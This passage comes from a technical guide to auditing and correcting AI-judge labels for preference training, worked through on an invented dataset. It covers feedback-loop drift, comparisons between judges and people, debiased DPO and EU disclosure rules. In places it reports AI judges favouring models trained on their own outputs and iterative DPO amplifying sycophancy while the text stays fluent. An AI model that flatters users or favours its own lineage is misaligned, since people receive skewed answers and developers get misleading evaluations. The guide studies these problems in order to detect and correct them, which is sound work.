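$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] \ge \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

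where $r_*$ is the highest score the first model could reach. The last term is positive as long as answers differ in score. The average of $e^r$ must therefore keep rising until every answer scores the same, whether or not $r$ has anything to do with quality. If X-3 supplies the scores and then grades the policy, the developers should expect good grades.

The length bias in the invented dataset shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose half of the policy's answers are long at first, all answers are equally useful, and each round selects one of two candidates. The judge's labels gave longer answers a bonus of 0.56, and the human labels gave them a bonus of 0.20. The table shows the share of long answers by round.

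| Data for each round | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers selected with the judge's bonus | 57% | 81% | 95% |
| Answers selected with the human bonus | 52% | 62% | 73% |
| Half selected with the judge's bonus, half original | 53% | 57% | 57% |

Even the mild human preference dominates if the loop runs long enough. Original data limits the drift but doesn't remove it, which agrees with what Ferbach and colleagues proved for mixed data. The calculation assumes that each model reproduces its training data perfectly, so real drift may be slower or less regular.

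*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) showed that training can amplify a bias that accompanies better answers, even though the labellers don't prefer the bias itself.

Experiments with language models have given more mixed results than the theory predicts. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism and misanthropy, then trained them repeatedly on their own output. With ordinary fine-tuning, the traits mostly faded or stayed constant. Amplification was rare and sensitive to small changes in the setup. In one case, a trait grew with 24 initial examples but almost vanished with 26. When traits did grow, the text usually deteriorated, in one case into rows of lucky emojis.

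With DPO, by contrast, traits reliably grew when each round continued from the previous model and treated its answers as better than the initial model's. The text often stayed coherent, so bad writing wouldn't have alerted anyone. Most of the growth disappeared when every round restarted from the initial model. Roe and colleagues always counted the newer answers as better, which a real judge might not do. But a judge that rewards the policy's latest habits would come close, and the invented policy does continue from its predecessor. Restarting each round from the same model is therefore a sensible precaution.

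The order of selection also matters. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) analyses loops in which a model's owner selects outputs first and the public then selects from what remains. If the two want the same things, variety shrinks to their shared favourites. If they want entirely different things, the public can only choose among the owner's favourites. The theory assumes that preferences are fixed and that the original data dwindles to a negligible share. It still suggests a problem with having an AI judge filter answers before people see them, because people can't choose an answer the judge has removed.

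### Comparing judge scores with blind human preference

The warning sign to track is a judge score that rises from round to round while blind human preference does not. After each round, the developers take 300 fresh prompts and compare the new policy's answers with those of the policy they started from. Three people judge each pair blind, and X-3 and a judge from a third family compare the same pairs. Suppose these are the new policy's win rates:

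| Round | Training judge (X-3) | Unrelated judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 66% | 62% | 61% |
| 3 | 73% | 64% | 60% |
| 4 | 79% | 66% | 59% |

Between rounds 2 and 4, X-3's figure rises by 13 points and the human figure falls by 2. The margin of error on the human change is about 8 points, so people's opinion of the policy may have fallen by as much as 10 points or risen by as much as 6, which is still less than the rise in X-3's figure. The developers have good evidence of improvement up to round 2 and none after it. The unrelated judge's win rate would have been a weaker warning, because it kept rising slowly, as one would expect if the judge shares some of X-3's errors. At a dollar per label, the human comparisons cost at least $900 a round.

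Li, Sun and colleagues compared model rankings on two public leaderboards, AlpacaEval 2.0, which used a GPT-4 judge, and LMArena, which used human votes. AlpacaEval 2.0 ranked three Vicuna models, which had learned from GPT-family output, an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena did, and it ranked the judge itself one place higher. This is weak evidence of leakage because there were so few models and the two sites used different questions, but the comparison is free to make.

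Human preferences can drift too. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models a loop in which people gradually come to like what the models produce. With no outside data, whichever kind of output has an early advantage eventually dominates, and people's preferences shift towards it. Human and judge scores could then rise together without the answers getting any better by the standards people started with. To check for this, the developers can set aside 100 pairs from the original reference sample and have new labellers judge them again in every round. If the majority verdicts on those pairs start to shift in a consistent direction, the labellers' standards have changed.

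## Correcting the labels and deciding whether to use the dataset

The developers of the invented dataset have found that their judge chooses longer answers too often, marks down African American English and favours model A, which learned from the judge. They can quite easily use the 600 human-labelled pairs they already have to correct an average over the whole dataset, but correcting what a model learns from the labels is harder.

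### Correcting an average

The judge prefers model A in 64% of the 50,000 pairs. On the reference sample, it prefers A in 65% and the human majority does in 57%, so it overstates A's share by 8 points there. The prediction-powered estimate takes the AI average over all $N$ pairs and adds the mean difference between human and AI labels on the $n$ sampled pairs:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat z_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(z_j-\hat z_j) = 0.64 + (0.57-0.65) = 0.56$$

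Here $\hat z$ is 1 when the judge prefers A, and $z$ is 1 when the human majority does. The formula works for any pattern of judge errors, as long as the 600 pairs are a random sample. The developers learn that people would prefer A in about 56% of pairs, but the formula doesn't change any labels or show which of the judge's verdicts are wrong. Any error that people share with the judge also stays in the estimate.

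The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat z)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(z-\hat z)}{n}$$

With 50,000 AI labels, the first term is tiny. The second depends on how often the judge and people disagree. Here they disagree on 22% of pairs, which gives a 95% margin of error of 3.7 points, compared with 4.0 points from the human labels alone. Reaching 3.7 points without the judge would take about 680 human-labelled pairs, so the 50,000 AI labels reduce the margin only as much as about 80 more human labels would.

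A tuned version does better by mixing the corrected estimate with the human-only one. It gives the corrected estimate the weight

$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z,\hat z)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat z)} \approx 0.56$$

and the human average the rest. The result is 56.4%, with a margin of 3.3 points. The AI labels are now worth about 250 extra pairs, which would have cost at least $750 at three human labels each.

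### Why more AI labels don't help much

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased method of this kind can multiply the effective number of human labels by more than $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and AI labels. In the invented dataset, $\rho$ is 0.55, so the limit is 1.43. Even if the judge labeled another million pairs, the 600 human labels would be equivalent to no more than about 860.

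Their best-known result, on evaluating new models, is that the limit is at most 2 if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. The invented judge doesn't meet that condition, because its 78% agreement rate is above A's 57% win rate, but its limit is still below 2. In tests on MT-Bench and the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found possible savings above a factor of two only when strong models judged a much weaker one. The tested models are now old, but the proof applies to any judge.

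A judge can have a high agreement rate with people and still be unreliable. At 78% agreement, its estimate of A's win rate could be off by as much as 22 points in either direction. When one model nearly always wins, a judge can also match people often by chance alone, in which case its labels carry no useful information.

With very few human labels, accepting a little bias can be worthwhile if it reduces random error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the judge's error rates and the quantity of interest together, and restricts the error rates to ranges that the human sample makes plausible. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% in a version that handled the judge's confident and doubtful verdicts separately. Both reductions were largest with few labels. The method could help with a small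 topic such as personal advice.

### Putting the correction into training

Xia and colleagues apply the same idea to DPO. If $\ell(z)$ is the ordinary DPO loss on a pair with label $z$, debiased DPO minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\ell_i(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} w_j\big[\ell_j(\hat z_j)-\ell_j(z_j)\big]$$

The first sum is the usual training loss on AI labels. The second sum, over the human sample, estimates how far the AI labels distort that loss. The weights $w_j$ adjust for human-labelled answers that come from different models than the AI-labelled ones. In the invented dataset, both sets of pairs come from models A and B and the reference sample is random, so every weight is 1.

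The bracket is zero wherever the judge and people agree, so only the 132 disagreements matter. For each one, the bracket equals $-m_j$, where $m_j$ is the margin by which the policy's implied score favours the judge's choice over the human choice. Subtracting it adds $m_j/600$ to the loss, which pushes the policy towards the human choice. An ordinary pair has a weight of 1/50,000, so one disagreement affects the policy more than 80 times as strongly.

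The ordinary loss flattens out once the labelled winner is well ahead, but the corrected loss keeps falling as the margin grows. A large model could therefore keep lowering the loss by memorising the 132 pairs, without learning anything general. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that scores are bounded. In practice, the developers should hold back some human-labelled pairs and stop training when performance on them stops improving.

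The theory also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes human preferences, that the policy can represent them, and that the human comparisons are independent. Independence is doubtful when the same three people label many pairs. In the general result, the part of the error due to the human sample shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that part takes 16 times as many human labels. Under stronger conditions, it takes four times as many.

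Xia and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. For each task, they built a bias into the AI labels, which agreed with the clean labels only 63–67% of the time. By default, 20% of the training pairs had clean labels. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Task and built-in bias | Final grader | DPO, mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO, all clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, position | Source of the clean labels | 83.1 | 86.8 | 89.9 |
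| Summaries, length | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8 | 74.6 | 81.6 |
| Summaries, length | GPT-6 Luna | 71.9 | 74.1 | 77.2 |
| Dialogue, self-preference | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0 | 59.7 | 64.5 |
| Dialogue, self-preference | GPT-6 Luna | 53.8 | 55.4 | 58.9 |

The correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap between mixed and clean labels. It kept its advantage with GPT-6 Luna, which was not used to make the data. The dialogue results are less certain because each figure has a margin of error of 1.9 points. None of the margins in the table include variation between training runs.

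These clean labels came from models instead of human judges. A reward model labelled the film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the pairs for the other two tasks. The results therefore show that a small set of labels from one source can shift training towards that source's preferences. People are less consistent than a model, so using their labels would make the correction noisier.

Xia and colleagues also varied the share of clean labels for summaries. At 5%, or about 740 pairs, the gain over mixed labels was 2.4 points with Claude Haiku as grader and 0.4 with GPT-6 Luna. This test is the closest in size to the invented dataset's 600 pairs, so the developers should expect a small improvement at best.

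### What other repairs do to noise and bias

| Repair | Label noise | Label bias |
|---|---|---|
| Drop doubtful pairs | Falls, but so does the amount of data | Stays wherever the judge was confident |
| Relabel with the same judge, naming the bias | Changes little | Falls if the judge can act on the warning |
| Relabel with people | Falls with enough labels per pair | Falls to the level of people's own bias |
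| Reweight pairs by a feature | Rises slightly | Falls for that feature only |
| Use a noise-robust loss | Does less harm | Can do more harm |
| Use debiased DPO | Rises, because the human sample is small | Falls on average, even if nobody has named it |

**Dropping pairs.** For less than $500, the developers can run the judge on all 50,000 pairs with the answers swapped and drop the roughly 13% where its verdict changes. The remaining labels no longer depend on order, but the length bias remains. When developers filter by score margin, the threshold matters. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that a low threshold did little to remove bias from GPT-4's labels.

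Filtering can help a lot when the labels are very bad. In 2025, two Llama 3.1 models relabelled 5,000 human-labelled pairs about harmlessness and reversed 53% and 54% of the human preferences, which is worse than chance. The labels came from comparing the probabilities each model assigned to the two answers, not from asking which answer was less harmful. A small model trained on the 8B model's labels picked the human choice on 49% of test pairs. Dropping every pair whose label contradicted a separate reference model raised this to 60%, compared with 65% for ordinary DPO on the human labels.

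On 10,000 clean human labels, the same filter lowered accuracy from 67% to 62%. The filter replaces some of the judge's preferences with the reference model's, which helps only if the reference model's preferences are closer to people's than the judge's are.

**Relabelling.** *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tested two simple ways to get better verdicts from the same judge. Naming the bias in the instructions raised Gemma 4 26B's accuracy from 0.510 to 0.748 on pairs designed to expose a bias towards authority. Having the judge criticise its first verdict and then decide again raised its accuracy on pairs testing for length bias from 0.764 to 0.916, and this method rarely made a judge worse. Both methods need someone to identify the bias first, and a warning doesn't always work. For example, telling GPT-4 to be impartial barely changed its preference for models trained on its outputs.

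Disagreement with a second judge is a better guide to which pairs people should relabel than whether the first judge chose the longer answer. In the test on coding pairs, the first judge was wrong in 44% of its disagreements with candidate D. It chose the longer answer on about 31,800 pairs and disagrees with people on 24% of them, compared with 18% of the others. Collecting three human labels for each of those 31,800 pairs would cost over $95,000.

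**Reweighting.** Reweighting pairs can remove a bias from the dataset as a whole, but it doesn't make the labels more accurate. The judge chose the longer answer in 382 of the 600 sampled pairs, and people chose it in 330. Multiplying the training loss by 0.86 for pairs where the judge chose the longer answer, and by 1.24 for the rest, makes the judge's weighted share match the human share. A reward model with length as its only input would then fit the human length bonus of 0.20 instead of 0.56, and the effective sample size would fall by only 3%. But the share of the total weight on wrong labels would hardly change, from 22% to 21.5%.

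A length correction should aim to match how often people prefer the longer answer, not an even split. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that correcting for length helped on LLMBar, where length was irrelevant to quality, but did harm on SummEval, where people scored longer summaries higher. On Nectar, which has seven answers to each prompt, the correction reduced the share of top-two answers the method identified from 0.58 to 0.52. However, GPT-4 ranked the Nectar answers, so the rankings themselves may include a bias toward longer answers.

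**Noise-robust losses.** If a known share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped at random, a standard correction replaces the loss $\ell(z)$ with

$$\tilde\ell(z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(1-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Training then treats an observed win rate $p$ as $(p-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. For example, if random flips in a fifth of the labels ($\varepsilon = 0.2$) lower the better answer's win rate from 90% to 74%, the formula recovers exactly 90%.

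If the errors all favour the longer answer, as labeller L's did, the same formula raises the win rate for longer answers from 70% to 83% and the bonus for length from 0.85 to 1.61. A developer who knows only that 20% of the labels are wrong can therefore nearly double the bias towards longer answers by treating the errors as random noise.

### Training on each version

To test whether a repair improves the policy, the developers train one policy on the original labels and one on the repaired labels, then have people compare the answers blind. Agreement statistics can't show whether the policy improved. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* made the same kind of comparison between policies trained on AI feedback and on human feedback, and *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to documenting AI judges, cites that experiment as an example of validation.

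Both policies should start from the same model and use the same settings. If the repair dropped 6,500 pairs, the developers should also drop 6,500 random pairs from the original version. Otherwise, they won't know whether the labels or the amount of data made the difference. The test prompts should be new and come from real use. The developers should also test the starting model, since the policy trained on the repaired labels could beat the one trained on the original labels and still be no better than the starting model.

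Suppose the developers train three policies on each version with different random seeds, pair each policy from one version with one from the other, and compare each pair on 400 new prompts. The repaired version wins 52%, 55% and 58% of the time. The choice of prompts alone would produce about that much spread, so it is reasonable to pool the results, which gives 55% with a margin of error of 2.8 points. If the three results had been 45%, 55% and 65%, the average would be the same, but the runs would differ too much to support a conclusion. Collecting three human labels for each of the 1,200 comparisons would cost at least $3,600.

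A judge could reduce that cost through the prediction-powered estimate, but only with new human labels. The 8-point correction from the reference sample may not apply here, because it measures how X-3 misjudges A against B, and the judge may misjudge two versions of the policy quite differently.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that such reuse can make the worse of two models look better. The paper measures a judge by $J$, the share of correct answers it accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's, and reusing a correction across the two models produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign. The error from a mismatch grows in proportion to $1/J$. For the invented judge, $J$ is 0.53 if preferring A counts as accepting, so any mismatch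 would nearly double.

Since people may share the judge's taste for length, the developers should also report how long each policy's answers are.

### Accept, repair or reject

The developers should write down their rule before they see the results, and apply it to each topic separately. A reasonable rule for the invented dataset has three outcomes:

- **Accept** the labels as they are if people agree with each other well enough to serve as a yardstick, the judge passes the agreement test, and the 95% range for every measured bias stays within five points of zero.
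- **Repair** them if the fault has a known place or direction. The new labels must pass the same tests on fresh pairs and must not lose the blind comparison.
- **Reject** them if they barely beat chance, if people's own labels are too inconsistent to test them, or if the repaired version fails.

The five-point limit is a compromise between strictness and sample size. With 600 pairs, a judge that disagreed with people as often as this one would have a margin of error of about 3.7 points even if it had no bias, so a three-point limit would reject it. Developers who want a stricter limit need a larger sample.

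| Part of the dataset | Main finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, 30,000 pairs | 15% of tested labels are wrong, but running the programs exposes the errors | Repair: keep pairs in which exactly one program works, and label them from the result |
| Writing, 17,500 pairs | The judge's overall length bias is 8.7 points, and it favours its student | Repair: relabel with an unrelated judge that has instructions about length |
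| Advice, 2,500 pairs | Kappa with people is about 0.14 | Reject the AI labels |

A team that rejects the advice labels can still keep the prompts and answers. People could label all 2,500 pairs three times for about $7,500, and their labels would be usable if they agreed with each other well enough. The dataset would still need many more advice prompts to match real use.

The 9.4-point dialect penalty is a separate obstacle. Good average results can't make up for it, because the people it affects may be a small part of the average. Any new judge must also pass the matched-pair test. The developers should attempt at most two repairs, each tested on a fresh sample, because a bad judge will eventually pass if it is tested often enough.

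### What to publish with the dataset

European Union law requires companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market to publish a summary of their training content that follows the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template's section on synthetic data expressly includes AI feedback used in reinforcement learning. Companies must state whether they used synthetic data and in what form, such as text or images. They must name any general-purpose models on the market that generated it and link to those models' summaries where available. They must also give information about any other models they used, including their own unreleased ones.

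Human labels that a provider commissioned go in a different section, with a description in words. Public datasets, including synthetic ones, go in the section for public data. The European Commission excludes AI used only to clean or enrich data, so a model that only filtered out bad prompts might not appear in the summary.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and covers open-source models too. Models that were already on the market have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

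For the invented dataset, the summary would name X-2, X-3 Small and X-3 if they are on the market. It would not have to give the number of AI labels, how often they matched human ones or which way they leaned. A reader could learn that X-3 supplied feedback without learning that it favoured its own student. The developers should therefore publish a fuller record alongside the dataset:

- The lineage record, the judge's exact instructions and the order in which it read the answers.
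- How they drew the reference sample, with every individual human label and an anonymous identifier for each labeller.
- The original AI label next to the corrected one for each pair, with the reason for the change.
- The results of every test by topic, with margins of error and the limits they had set in advance, including tests that the judge failed.
- The blind comparisons from each training run, and any uses for which they rejected the dataset.

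Keeping the original labels matters most if the correction turns out to be wrong, because another team can then undo it or try a different one on the same pairs without paying for the labels again.
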